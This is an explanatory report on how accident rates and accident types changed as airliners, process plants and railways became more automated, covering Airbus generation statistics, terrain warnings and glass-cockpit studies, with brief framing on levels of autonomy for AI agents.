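# How accidents changed as aviation and industrial automation grew more capable, and what this suggests about AI agents

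## What counts as automation, and how are accidents counted?

Automation is machinery or software that does a control, monitoring or decision task a person used to do. Airlines, process plants (refineries, chemical works, power stations) and railways have adopted it in stages over roughly the past century. Most of their recorded accident rates broadly fell, but some kinds of accident appeared or became more prominent. In some, crews lost track of what the automation was doing or failed when they had to take over at short notice. Occasionally, the automation caused the problem by itself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation leaves people with the hardest tasks, and the accident record is one way to test that idea.

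Companies now give work to AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task through many steps, using tools and acting with little direct instruction. Agents have only a short accident history, so the longer record from aviation and industrial automation is an obvious place to look for a comparison. That comparison depends a good deal on how we define "automation", "more capable" and "accident".

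Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, traces the definition of automation from a 1956 version, "replacement of man by machine or use of machines to control machines", to a widely adopted one that Charles Billings proposed in a 1991 NASA report: a process that controls a function or task without human intervention. Billings' definition fits an autopilot better than a ground-proximity alarm, which controls nothing but does take over some of the watching that the crew used to do. The broader definition above includes the alarm.

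### The machines

An autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces to reach and hold a target the pilot has chosen. *Automated Flight Control*, a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handbook chapter on light aircraft, explains the steps. To turn to a heading of 270 degrees, the pilot dials in the number and engages heading mode. A computer called the flight director reads the current heading and bank angle, then works out which way to turn and how steeply. Electric actuators called servos then move the controls to make the turn.

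A mode is the setting that determines which target an automated system holds, such as a heading, an altitude or a descent rate. In heading mode, the autopilot does not follow the programmed route and will hold the heading until the fuel runs out. In vertical-speed mode, it holds a rate of climb. If the pilot sets a higher rate than the engines can sustain, the autopilot in the light aircraft described in the FAA's chapter will fly the aircraft into a stall, in which the wing no longer produces enough lift.

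The autothrottle (some manufacturers say autothrust) does a similar job for the engines. The pilot selects a speed or another target, and the autothrottle sets the thrust. The two systems interact, because an aircraft can hold its speed either by changing thrust or by raising and lowering the nose. The FAA wants pilots to be able to tell from the mode display which of these is happening, according to its 2022 guidance to airlines, *Flightpath Management*. A flight management system is the computer that coordinates these systems. It holds the route, helps control the path both sideways and vertically, and may also manage thrust and monitor fuel flow.

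A glass cockpit replaces dials with electronic screens, including a moving map. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* dates glass cockpits and the flight management system to the generation of jets that entered service from 1980. The next generation began in 1988 with the Airbus A320 and brought fly-by-wire control, in which computers read the input from the pilot or the autopilot and send electrical signals to the actuators that move the control surfaces. There is no direct mechanical link between the pilot's controls and those surfaces.

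When a computer relays the pilot's inputs to the control surfaces, it can also override them. Envelope protection is flight-control software that stops pilots from exceeding limits such as the stall angle. Airbus (2023) says that on its aircraft the software also limits speed, nose-up and nose-down angle, bank, and the load on the structure. These protections keep working after any single system failure, but certain combinations of failures remove some or all of them. Pulling back on the stick can then cause a stall that the software would have prevented.

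Manufacturers disagree about how firm the limits should be. Aviation Today (1999) described hard limits that stop the pilot from loading the aircraft beyond 2.5 times the force of gravity, even though the structure's safety margin suggests it could take about 3.8. Boeing gave its 777 soft limits, with warnings and heavier controls as the pilot approaches the threshold.

The basic unit of automation in a process plant is the control loop. A sensor measures a quantity such as the level in a tank, a controller compares the reading with a set value, and a valve opens or closes to reduce the difference. A large plant runs hundreds of loops or more at once while a few operators watch from a control room. A separate safety shutdown system, normally with its own sensors and valves, acts only when a reading crosses a dangerous limit. It then stops the process by cutting off the feed or the heat.

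Train protection resembles a shutdown system. A driver operates the train, and the equipment applies the brakes if the train passes a stop signal or goes too fast. In driverless operation, computers start the train, control its speed and stop it at the platform. Some driverless lines keep a staff member aboard to deal with problems, while others run with no staff aboard. When something fails, a train can stop and a plant can shut down. These conditions are called safe states, and an airliner at cruising altitude has no equivalent.

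### Three senses of "more capable"

A machine can become more reliable at one task, like an autopilot that holds altitude with fewer unexpected disconnections than the previous model. It can take on more tasks, as when flight management systems added route-following to autopilots that had only held a heading. It can also gain authority over the person using it, meaning more power to act without asking or to block what the person does.

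The range of tasks a system covers and its authority over the operator can vary independently. Train protection covers one narrow task and has almost complete authority over the driver within it. A flight management system covers far more, yet the pilot can disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. Airbus' hard limits and Boeing's soft ones do the same job, but the hard limits have more authority over the pilot.

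Researchers have built scales that rank automation by its authority. Gawron reproduces a ten-level scale from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto, at level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person. A scale like this works for a single function, but a whole cockpit is harder to rank. The FAA advises airlines not to define rigid "levels of automation" because crews switch the autopilot, autothrottle and other features on and off independently, in combinations that have no simple order.

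Greater reliability, wider coverage and more authority should affect accidents differently. Greater reliability reduces failures, but it also means operators rarely encounter those that remain. Wider coverage gives operators more modes to track. More authority lets the machine block some human errors, but leaves the operator less able to correct it when its data are wrong.

All three senses apply to AI agents, though the vocabulary differs. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) calls coverage "generality" and cites a definition of it as the range of tasks on which a system reaches some target level of performance. Coverage then depends on the reliability required, so an agent that counts as general when it only has to succeed half the time may look narrow when it has to succeed 99 times in 100. The framework's other three dimensions, as listed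 in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026), are autonomy, efficacy (the ability to act directly on the environment) and goal complexity.

Autonomy is the closest concept to authority. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat it as a design decision, separate from what the agent can do. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator does the long-term planning and calls on the agent for help. An approver is involved only when the agent hits an obstacle it cannot resolve, and an observer watches while the agent does all the planning and work. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) also separates autonomy from capability, giving the examples of an agent with few tools and no supervision, which has high autonomy, and an agent with many tools that keeps asking its user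 for feedback, which has low autonomy.

The match with aviation is imperfect because an observer who can still halt the agent has a kind of control that a pilot lacks over a hard limit. Also, most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). A rising autonomy score may therefore show that the agent got better at its tasks without showing how closely anyone supervises it.

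### What counts as an accident

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) defines an accident as an event in which the aeroplane is substantially damaged, or someone is killed or seriously injured from being in it, touching it or standing in its jet blast. The event must happen between when anyone boards intending to fly and when everyone has left the aeroplane. A fatal accident is one that kills someone within 30 days. A hull loss is an accident that destroys the aeroplane or causes damage that the owner never repairs.

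The term "accident" therefore includes events less serious than the word suggests. Of the 36 accidents Boeing lists for 2025, three were fatal. In ten others, the plane's tail hit the runway on landing and nobody was hurt.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) defines an incident as any event, other than an accident, that affects or could affect the safety of a flight, according to text reproduced by the Civil Aviation Authority of Sri Lanka. A serious incident is one that very nearly became an accident. *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004), from the British government, gives examples such as a near collision, or an aircraft under control that only just missed the ground. When a crew catches an automation failure in time to prevent an accident, the event is counted as an incident if someone reports it, but it does not appear in the accident statistics.

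Boeing and Airbus count accidents differently, which affects comparisons. Boeing includes training and ferry flights, while Airbus counts only flights carrying passengers, cargo or mail for revenue. Airbus' definition of a fatal accident also covers serious injury, but its tally does not seem to follow that definition. It lists a regional jet that overturned on landing in Toronto in February 2025 as a non-fatal hull loss, although Boeing reports two serious injuries. Airbus also points out that as an aircraft ages and loses value, less damage is needed for it to count as a hull loss. Damage that would be repaired on a new jet can therefore write off an old one, which makes older designs look somewhat worse on this measure.

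Both companies exclude sabotage, military action, and events that investigators have not yet classified. Their 2025 counts therefore omit the crash of Air India Flight 171, which killed 260 people, because investigators have not yet classified it.

Both companies sort accidents by what happened to the aircraft, and neither has a category for automation. Loss of control in flight means that the crew could not keep the aircraft in controlled flight. Controlled flight into terrain means that an aircraft under control flew into ground, water or an obstacle. Automation might contribute to accidents of either type, but it doesn't have to. In one of the 2025 accidents on Boeing's list, a Boeing 787's altitude fluctuated after the autopilot disconnected, seriously injuring one person. In two others, someone was seriously hurt when the aeroplane responded to an instruction from its collision-avoidance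 system, which may have been working as intended. Whether these accidents "involve automation" is a judgement, and researchers who use different definitions will get different totals.

### Rates, averages and shares

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by exposure, the amount of activity that could have produced one. Boeing divides by departures because accidents correlate more strongly with departures than with hours flown. That makes sense if much of the danger is in takeoff and landing, because a ten-hour flight takes off and lands as often as a one-hour flight. Railways often divide by train-kilometres and factories divide by hours worked, so rates from different industries are not directly comparable.

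Fatal airline accidents are now so rare that one year's rate is a poor measure of the underlying risk. Airbus counted four in 2024 and three in 2025. If the risk stayed constant at an average of four a year, chance alone would still produce two or fewer in about a quarter of years and six or more in about a fifth. Over ten years, the expected total is 40, and typical random variation falls from half the expected number to about a sixth. Airbus therefore plots ten-year moving averages, in which each point covers the latest ten years. As a result, a sudden change in risk takes years to show fully, and a new generation of aircraft has no point on the chart until its tenth year in service.

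An overall rate can also hide changes in the accident profile, meaning the frequency, type, and severity of accidents. Gawron describes a 1988 study of an appliance factory in which fractures fell by 39% and inflamed joints rose by 124% after computer automation. She also cites a 1990 literature review of automated production, which concluded that accidents tend to become less frequent but more severe.

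The easiest mistake is to confuse a rate with a share, the fraction of all accidents that belong to one kind. In this invented example, an airline industry automates and becomes much safer:

| Per 10 million flights | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 100 | 20 | down 80% |
| Accidents involving automation | 10 | 8 | down 20% |
| All other accidents | 90 | 12 | down 87% |
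| Share involving automation | 10% | 40% | four times as large |

Automation's share of accidents can be misleading. It can quadruple even as passengers become less likely to be in an accident involving automation, if the rate of other accidents falls faster. Raw counts can mislead as well. If traffic tripled from 10 million flights a year to 30 million, accidents involving automation could rise from 10 a year to 24 while their rate fell from 1 per million flights to 0.8.

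The change in risk also depends on which flights are counted, because only aircraft that carry the automation can have accidents involving it. If only 2 million of the earlier 10 million flights had the equipment, those 10 accidents amount to 50 per 10 million automated flights. If every later flight had it, the later rate is 8 per 10 million, so the risk per automated flight fell by 84%, compared with the 20% fall in the table.

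## Did accident rates fall as airliners became more automated?

Accident rates fell steeply as airliners became more automated. In the 2026 edition of its accident report, Airbus sorts large jets into four generations by cockpit and flight-control technology. Each generation ends with a lower accident rate than the one before it.

Generation 1 jets, which include the Boeing 707 and Douglas DC-8, entered service from 1952 with dials, gauges and early autopilots. Generation 2 arrived in 1964 with more elaborate autopilots and autothrottles, on jets such as the Boeing 727 and the first 737s and 747s. Generation 3 covers the glass-cockpit jets from 1980 on, including the Boeing 757 and 767, later versions of the 737, and regional jets such as the Bombardier CRJ. Generation 4 covers the fly-by-wire jets from 1988 on, including the Airbus A320, the Boeing 777 and 787, the Embraer E-Jets and every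 Airbus now in production. Roughly, automation took on more tasks in generations 2 and 3, and in generation 4 it also gained more authority over the pilot.

Airbus charts a ten-year average for each generation for as long as those jets make more than a million flights a year. These are the last values in each series:

| Generation | Series ends | Fatal accidents per million flights | Hull losses per million flights |
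|---|---|---|---|
| 1: early autopilots | 1981 | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2: more elaborate autopilot and autothrottle | 2008 | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3: glass cockpit, flight management system | 2025 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4: fly-by-wire, envelope protection | 2025 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The fatal accident rate fell by 98% between the first row and the last, from about one in every 400,000 flights to one in every 25 million. The biggest proportional drop, 87%, came between generations 2 and 3. The rate fell by 71% between generations 3 and 4.

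However, only the figures for generations 3 and 4 cover the same years. The generation 1 figure is an average over the ten years to 1981, when airports, simulators, weather forecasts and air traffic control were more primitive.

Airbus' older edition, *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2015*, partly fills this gap. For the ten years to 2015, it gives fatal accident rates per million flights of 1.70 for generation 2, 0.20 for generation 3 and 0.10 for generation 4, so the newer generations still had lower rates over the same years. The generation 2 figure is uncertain because those jets made only about 270,000 flights in 2015, when a single fatal accident would have meant a yearly rate of 3.7. The 1.70 is also well above the 1.11 in the table, which means that the million-flight cut-off leaves out a late period in which the old jets did worse.

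Together, the two editions also show that accident rates fell within generations. Between 2015 and 2025, the ten-year average dropped from 0.20 to 0.14 for generation 3 and from 0.10 to 0.04 for generation 4. Chance could explain some of this, since the accidents are few. Still, the replacement of older cockpits with newer ones should not be credited with the whole decline in accident rates.

### Why loss of control now leads the list

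Airbus also compares the generations by type of accident, using average fatal accident rates from 1958 to 2025. Controlled flight into terrain was 87% less frequent on generation 3 than on generation 2. The newer jets had better navigation displays and, later, a terrain awareness and warning system, which alerts the crew when the aircraft gets dangerously close to the ground. Loss of control was 91% less frequent on generation 4 than on generation 3, and runway excursions, in which an aircraft veers off the runway or runs past its end, were 60% less frequent.

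Because the rates of some types of accident fell more than others, the mix of accidents changed. Loss of control accounted for 32% of fatal accidents between 2005 and 2025, more than any other category. Controlled flight into terrain and runway excursions accounted for 18% each. These shares alone don't show that crews of automated airliners became more likely to lose control.

Across all generations of airliner, the ten-year average rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents fell by 72% between 2005 and 2025, and the rate for controlled flight into terrain fell by 94%. That left 28% of the old loss-of-control rate and 6% of the old terrain rate, so the ratio of loss-of-control accidents to terrain accidents grew almost fivefold.

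In 2025, the rates were 0.030 per million flights for loss of control and 0.007 for flight into terrain. Working backwards from these gives 2005 rates of about 0.11 and 0.12. The two rates were roughly level then, and rounding makes it impossible to say which was higher. By 2025, loss of control was about four times as common as flight into terrain.

The 2015 edition shows a similar pattern over an earlier, overlapping period. In the 20 years to 2015, the rate of terrain accidents fell to a seventh of its former level and the loss-of-control rate halved, while the runway excursion rate stayed about the same. Airbus called this "a very unequal success". Loss of control became the leading accident category because terrain accidents fell faster, and its own rate did not rise over either period.

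Airbus counts no fatal accidents of either type on generation 4 jets in the last decade. On the older generation 3 jets, the ten-year rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents was 0.06 per million flights in 2025.

Generation 4 jets still carry some risk, even though they had no accidents in the ten-year window. The window no longer includes Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 whose crew lost control of it over the Atlantic in 2009. Generation 4 jets made 14.1 million flights in 2015 and about 21 million in 2025, with a deep dip during the pandemic, so a reasonable guess for the decade is around 160 million flights. With no accidents in that many flights, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.02 per million. That would be a third of the generation 3 rate, so the advantage looks real even in that case.

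The categories don't show how often automation contributed to the remaining accidents. Airbus also excludes from "loss of control" any accident it attributes primarily to a failed system or component. If a faulty sensor misled the flight computers and the crew then lost control, Airbus could classify the accident as a system failure, a category that made up 5% of fatal accidents between 2005 and 2025. A falling loss-of-control rate is therefore good evidence that crews lose control less often, but weaker evidence about the automation.

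### The airlines' own count

The International Air Transport Association, the main trade body for airlines, keeps a separate count. IATA (2026) recorded 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. The rate was lower than the 1.42 of 2024 but slightly higher than the five-year average of 1.27. Eight of the accidents were fatal, and 394 people on board died, about twice the five-year average of 198. None of the 51 was a loss-of-control accident, and the only earlier year without one was 2020.

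IATA's figure of 1.32 is about 15 times Airbus' 2025 rate of 0.09 fatal accidents per million flights, mostly because the two organisations count different things. Airbus counts only fatal accidents and hull losses. IATA also includes an accident if the aircraft has major structural damage and the repair costs more than $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower. Tail strikes and landing gear problems were among the most common accidents on IATA's list.

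Airbus and IATA also count different aircraft. Airbus covers jets that carry more than 40 passengers, plus cargo versions, while IATA includes turboprops (propeller aircraft with turbine engines) and sets its lower limit at a takeoff weight of 5,700 kg. Turboprops had 4.08 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 1.03 for jets, and accounted for half of the fatal accidents. One turboprop flew into terrain in the region of Russia and its neighbours, killing 48 people. This kind of accident has almost vanished from Airbus' charts, but those charts do not cover turboprops.

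Without turboprops, the two counts are close, with IATA listing four fatal jet accidents in 2025 and Airbus listing three. The difference appears to be the crash of Air India Flight 171, which only IATA includes.

The fatal accident rate also fell by more than a third in IATA's longer series, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. IATA's rate for all accidents probably understates the improvement, because IATA has not raised its $1 million damage threshold with inflation since 2005, so it now counts damage that would once have fallen below the threshold.

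The absence of loss-of-control accidents in 2025 could be due to chance. At Airbus' ten-year rate of 0.030 per million flights, the world's large jets would have about one fatal loss-of-control accident a year, and about a third of years would have none by chance. IATA's count is wider, so such years should be rarer in it, and it has had only two. Airbus' yearly counts also vary widely, from no fatal accidents and one hull loss in 2023 to four fatal accidents and 12 hull losses in 2024, according to its *Aviation safety trends show need for continued vigilance* (2025).

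### Weak points in the data

Airbus has a commercial interest in the comparison. It sells generation 4 jets, and its aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025. It also defined the generation by a feature that its A320 introduced, though several Boeing and Embraer models benefit from the same grouping. Airbus' interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to check how much the result depends on the company's choices.

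One such choice concerns the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Airbus places it in generation 3 because, by definition, aircraft without fly-by-wire envelope protection belong there. The two MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which automatic controls acted on wrong sensor data, therefore count against the older generation, even though the MAX was a new aircraft with new automation.

Airlines made nearly 34 million flights in 2019, and generation 4 jets flew about half of them. By a rough calculation, moving the two MAX crashes from generation 3 to generation 4, but leaving the MAX's other flights in generation 3, would raise the generation 4 rate from 0.04 to about 0.05 and lower the generation 3 rate from 0.14 to about 0.13. The generation 3 rate would then be about two and a half times the generation 4 rate, instead of three and a half times.

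The Air India crash is another gap because investigators have yet to classify it. On June 12, 2025, the Boeing 787 lost thrust shortly after takeoff from Ahmedabad and crashed, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground.

Investigators of the Air India crash found early on that the cockpit's fuel control switches had moved to the cutoff position, according to The Week's *One year of Air India tragedy* (2026), but they had not settled why. In July 2026 the Indian government said investigators had found no abnormality in the switches' locking mechanism and were still examining the thrust control module, according to IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026). On November 18 the government's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the investigation was in its final stage and asked to adjourn the case for two to three weeks, according to Business Standard's *Investigation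 into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026).

Airbus should count the crash under generation 4 if investigators find a technical fault or a mistake, but its definition will permanently exclude the crash if they find a deliberate act. Under the same rule, Airbus described 2015 as "the safest year ever by number of fatal accidents", with just one, even though a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an A320 into a mountainside that year, killing all 150 people on board.

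Adding the Air India crash would raise Airbus' ten-year generation 4 rate only slightly, from 0.04 to about 0.045 per million flights. The ten-year figure is the average of ten yearly rates. Generation 4 aircraft made about 21 million flights in 2025, so one more accident would add 0.048 per million to that year's rate and a tenth of that, about 0.005, to the average. Airbus also publishes a version that excludes accidents that killed only people on the ground. In that version, the generation 4 rate would rise by around a quarter, from 0.02 to about 0.025.

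The effect is small partly because a crash that kills 260 people adds no more to an accident rate than one that kills two. But Air India 171 alone accounts for 61% of the deaths on board in IATA's 2025 count.

The small number of accidents creates a bigger uncertainty. Generation 4's rate of 0.04 over roughly 160 million flights amounts to only six or seven fatal accidents in ten years, compared with about 20 for generation 3. With counts this small, the 95% margin of error is wide, and generation 3's underlying rate could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 8 times generation 4's.

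## How much of the fall was due to automation?

Automation probably explains a substantial part of the fall, but nobody can reliably say how much, because newer cockpits arrived together with better engines, simulators, crew training, procedures, air traffic control and regulation. Even Airbus, which has an incentive to credit its own technology, attributes "a notable part" of the improvement to regulation, training and safety culture.

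Some of the newer jets' better record may also come from their age and the airlines that fly them, rather than from automation. Strong carriers with good training departments tend to buy new jets and sell their old ones to carriers with less money. Between 2008 and 2015, the ten-year fatal accident rate of generation 2 jets rose by about half, even though their cockpits stayed much the same. Some of that rise may be chance, but some of it probably reflects the jets' age and the airlines that still flew them.

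Whether an accident is fatal also depends on what happens after the impact. In a study of 1,036 accidents to large passenger aircraft between 1968 and 2007, the FAA counted 672 as survivable. Stronger seats, fire-resistant cabins and faster evacuation can save lives in such accidents, regardless of how automated the cockpit is.

It is hard to tell from the timing of the decline how much automation contributed. *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) reports that the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight roughly halved every decade for five decades. A trend that steady doesn't point to any one invention. But airlines took decades to replace their fleets, so even a large effect from a new cockpit would look gradual.

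### What replacing the fleet can explain

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. In 2025, generation 3 jets made 41% of flights and generation 4 jets made 59%. With their ten-year fatal accident rates of 0.14 and 0.04 per million flights, the expected rate for the whole fleet is:

0.41 × 0.14 + 0.59 × 0.04 ≈ 0.08

The yearly rate fell by 0.30 between 2005 and 2025, from 0.39 to 0.09. If generation 3 jets had made every flight in 2025, the expected rate would have been 0.14. Generation 4 jets therefore lowered the 2025 rate by about 0.06, which is about a fifth as large as the fall since 2005.

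However, this leaves out the generation 2 jets, which still made 10% of flights in 2005, while generation 3 made 68% and generation 4 made 22%. Repeating the calculation for 2005 requires each generation's rate at that time. The closest substitutes are ten-year averages from about 2013 in the Australian news outlet Crikey: 1.62 for generation 2, 0.22 for generation 3 and 0.11 for generation 4.

| Mix of aircraft | Accident rates used | Expected fatal accidents per million flights |
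|---|---|---|
| 2005 | about 2013 | 0.34 |
| 2025 | about 2013 | 0.16 |
| 2025 | 2025 | 0.08 |

Changing only the mix of aircraft lowers the expected rate by 0.18, or 60% of the recorded fall. About 0.14 of that comes from replacing generation 2 jets with generation 3, and 0.04 from the growth of generation 4. The result depends heavily on the generation 2 rate, which is uncertain. If that rate is 1.11, the 2008 figure, instead of 1.62, the change in mix accounts for 43% of the fall.

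The estimates range from a fifth to three-fifths mostly because they answer different questions. The low figure is what generation 4 adds to today's fleet, and the higher ones are what 20 years of replacing aircraft achieved. None of them isolates the effect of automation. A new jet also brings new engines and often a different operator, so crediting its whole advantage to automation overstates automation's effect. But the calculation also misses automation that airlines added to existing jets, which appears as an improvement within a generation. The 2005 and 2025 rates are based on only about nine and three fatal accidents, so chance alone could easily move the 0.30 by 0.1 or more.

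The fall within generation 3 after 2015 is the best sign in Airbus' data that causes other than automation mattered, since these jets had glass cockpits throughout. Automation could still explain part of this fall, because airlines retired early models, bought later ones and fitted new equipment. Airbus says the share of flights on aircraft with both a flight management system and a terrain awareness and warning system grew from 68% to 99% over 20 years.

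### Terrain warnings and collision avoidance

A better test is to follow one device and the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. Terrain warning is the best case because regulators set deadlines for installing it in old aircraft as well as new ones.

The FAA first required a ground proximity warning system on large airliners in 1974. The system measured the height above the ground directly below, so it could give very little warning of a steep slope ahead. In December 1995 a Boeing 757, a generation 3 jet with this older system, hit a ridge near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people.

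The modern system also detects terrain ahead of the aircraft by comparing the aircraft's position with a stored map. After Cali, the FAA commissioned two studies from the Volpe Center, a government transport laboratory. Potter (2006), in *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)*, says the studies found that the system could have prevented 95% to 100% of the accidents they analysed. The FAA then required the system on new turbine-powered airliners from March 2002 and on existing ones by March 2005.

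According to Potter, no US-registered aeroplane with the system had flown into terrain as of May 2006. But only 14 months had passed since the final deadline. Studies of past accidents also have to assume that the crew would have responded to the warning, and crews don't always respond. In 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight hit a mountain in Indonesia, killing all 45 people on board, after the crew dismissed its terrain warnings as a fault.

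False alarms make this more likely. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) says pilots were becoming desensitised because the system sometimes sounded when they were in no danger. Airlines and regulators learned of the problem from voluntary reports, worked out what was triggering the alerts, and made changes that reduced them. So the safety gain came from both the device and the organisations that kept checking how crews used it.

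Since 2005, the worldwide rate of terrain accidents has fallen 94%, while the rate of loss-of-control accidents has fallen 72%. Better training, regulation and management should have reduced both, so comparing the two gives a crude check on the effect of these other causes. If they account for the whole 72% and reduced terrain accidents by the same proportion, something specific to terrain must have removed nearly 80% of the terrain accidents that were left. Terrain warnings are the obvious candidate, though navigation displays and better approach procedures were also meant to prevent these accidents.

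Collision avoidance systems work in a similar way but are harder to evaluate. Each aircraft's equipment queries the radio transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they will come closest. If a collision looks possible, one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The United States required this equipment on larger airliners by the end of 1993, after a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people.

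Airliners rarely collided in flight even before they carried collision-avoidance systems, so comparing accident counts before and after reveals little about the system's effect. The evidence for it comes mostly from simulated encounters and from near misses that crews resolved by following its instructions. Two collisions show its limits. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite their own equipment's instruction to climb, and 71 people died. In January 2025, a regional jet and a military helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67. They were a few hundred feet up, too low for the system to give climb or descend instructions.

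### Glass cockpits in light aircraft

Light aircraft allow a comparison that airliners don't, because in the early 2000s manufacturers built the same models in the same years with either a glass cockpit or conventional dials. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, expected the new cockpits to improve safety and set out to test this. Its study, described in NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), covered single-engine piston aircraft built from 2002 to 2006.

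AeroSafety World's *No Measurable Improvement* (2010) gives the size of the two groups. Trescott, in *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training*, breaks down the accidents, and Plane & Pilot's *Is Glass Safer?* has the rates by flying time:

| | Glass cockpit | Conventional dials |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 5,516 | 2,848 |
| Accidents, 2002–2008 | 125 | 141 |
| Fatal accidents, 2002–2008 | 39 | 23 |
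| Accidents per 100,000 hours, 2006–2007 | 3.71 | 3.77 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, 2006–2007 | 1.03 | 0.43 |

The total accident rates were almost identical with and without a glass cockpit, but the fatal rate was 2.4 times as high with one. The fatal rates are based on few accidents, so the true ratio could be quite different. Still, the NTSB found no significant improvement in safety.

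Glass-cockpit and conventional aircraft were used for different kinds of flying. Flying schools favoured conventional aircraft, which made short flights and had many of their accidents at low speed during takeoff or landing. Owners of glass-cockpit aircraft flew longer trips and spent more time in cloud. Trips that ended in accidents averaged 96 miles for glass-cockpit aircraft and 25 miles for conventional aircraft. The two groups' fatal accident rates were equally low on instructional flights but differed on personal and business flights.

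The glass group had a higher fatal rate in both good and bad visibility, and both by day and by night, so weather doesn't explain everything. The glass-cockpit pilots who had accidents also had more flying hours and higher qualifications than the others, so inexperience isn't an obvious explanation, although the data couldn't show how well they knew their particular displays.

Trescott, a flight instructor who specialises in glass cockpits, estimates that personal and business flying across the whole US light-aircraft fleet had 1.70 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in 2007. The glass group's rate was lower, at 1.03, but the wider fleet included aircraft more than 80 years old. When a member of the NTSB's board asked whether the aircraft or the mission made the difference, a staff member couldn't say for sure.

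According to Aviation Safety, the manufacturers' association objected that the study didn't compare like with like, and added that glass cockpits had themselves encouraged longer flights. If that is right, adjusting for the type of trip can show whether a glass cockpit makes a given flight safer, but not whether it makes its owner safer overall. The owner may now attempt flights that a pilot with dials would have cancelled, and the added risk could offset the benefit.

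The new displays also failed in unfamiliar ways. On a flight in New Mexico in 2007, a blockage in the tube that senses airspeed caused the pilot to lose the airspeed, altitude and climb-rate readings all at once. With conventional dials, the blockage would have affected only the airspeed reading. The display showed that a computer had failed, but not why or whether the pilot could fix it.

The Air Safety Institute, part of the pilots' association AOPA, also found no reduction in accidents in a larger study of about 20,000 aircraft delivered between 1996 and 2010. Flying's *Glass Cockpits Provide No Safety Benefit, Study Says* reports that the newer glass-cockpit aircraft had more accidents during takeoffs, landings and abandoned landings. AOPA points out that most light-aircraft accidents happen in daylight and good weather, when pilots least need better displays, and that nobody can count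 the pilots whom the displays helped out of trouble.

These studies cover the early years of glass cockpits. The fatal accident rate for US light aircraft reached a record low of 0.65 per 100,000 hours in 2023, according to General Aviation News' *Children of the Magenta Line* (2026). Glass cockpits were common by then and may have helped, but we can't tell from the record low alone because it has no comparison group.

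### The American safety campaign

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people. A White House commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years, and in 1997 the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to pursue that goal. Sources such as *CAST Safety Enhancements* often give the team's results as an 83% cut in fatality risk by 2007.

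The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) worked backwards from accidents. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, describes the method in AeroSafety World (2007). For terrain accidents, specialists set out the sequence of events in ten well-documented cases and listed 106 measures that might have prevented the accidents. Later groups found 192 for approach and landing and 292 for loss of control. CAST scored the measures for effectiveness and feasibility, then merged the best into a much shorter list. By October 2007, its members had completed 40 of 65 projects.

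The list included automation such as terrain warnings and airport surface radar, but also standard operating procedures, maintenance, pilot training and safety management. The design measures against loss of control, such as envelope protection and better autopilots, applied only to new aircraft designs. They can't have done much for the fleet flying in 2007, so any early reduction in loss-of-control accidents probably came mostly from training and procedures.

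The size of the cut depends on whether it is modelled or recorded. Matthews gives a modelled figure of 73% by the end of the 2007 fiscal year. CAST's analysts estimated how far each project would have reduced the risk of each past accident, weighted the accidents by severity, and tracked which projects had gone ahead. The number of accidents airlines had afterwards wouldn't change this estimate. Occupational Health & Safety's *Fatal Airplane Crashes Drop 65 Percent* (2007) reports that the recorded fatal accident rate fell 65% over the ten years to September 2007, short of the 80% target.

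The FAA (2018) dates the 83% fall to between 1998 and 2008. The figure can't be a simple comparison of deaths in those two years, because the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9* lists one death in 1998 and three in 2008. The FAA credits the fall to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

The size of the fall also depends on the baseline. According to *Safer Skies* (Duke, 2003), the original target used 1994–1996. Deaths averaged 262 a year in that period, compared with 28 a year in the three years before. The average for 2006–2008 was 18, a fall of 93% from the later baseline but only 36% from the earlier one. Traffic grew, so the risk per flight fell by more than either percentage. But the campaign began because of an unusually bad run, so deaths would probably have fallen somewhat without it. CAST's own model reduces this problem by using a longer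 baseline, from 1987 to 1996.

### Crew training and oversight

Crew resource management trains crews to share tasks, check each other and speak up when the captain makes a mistake. Airbus says it became standard practice in the 1980s. It is one of the main alternatives to automation as an explanation for safer flying, but there is little evidence that it prevents accidents.

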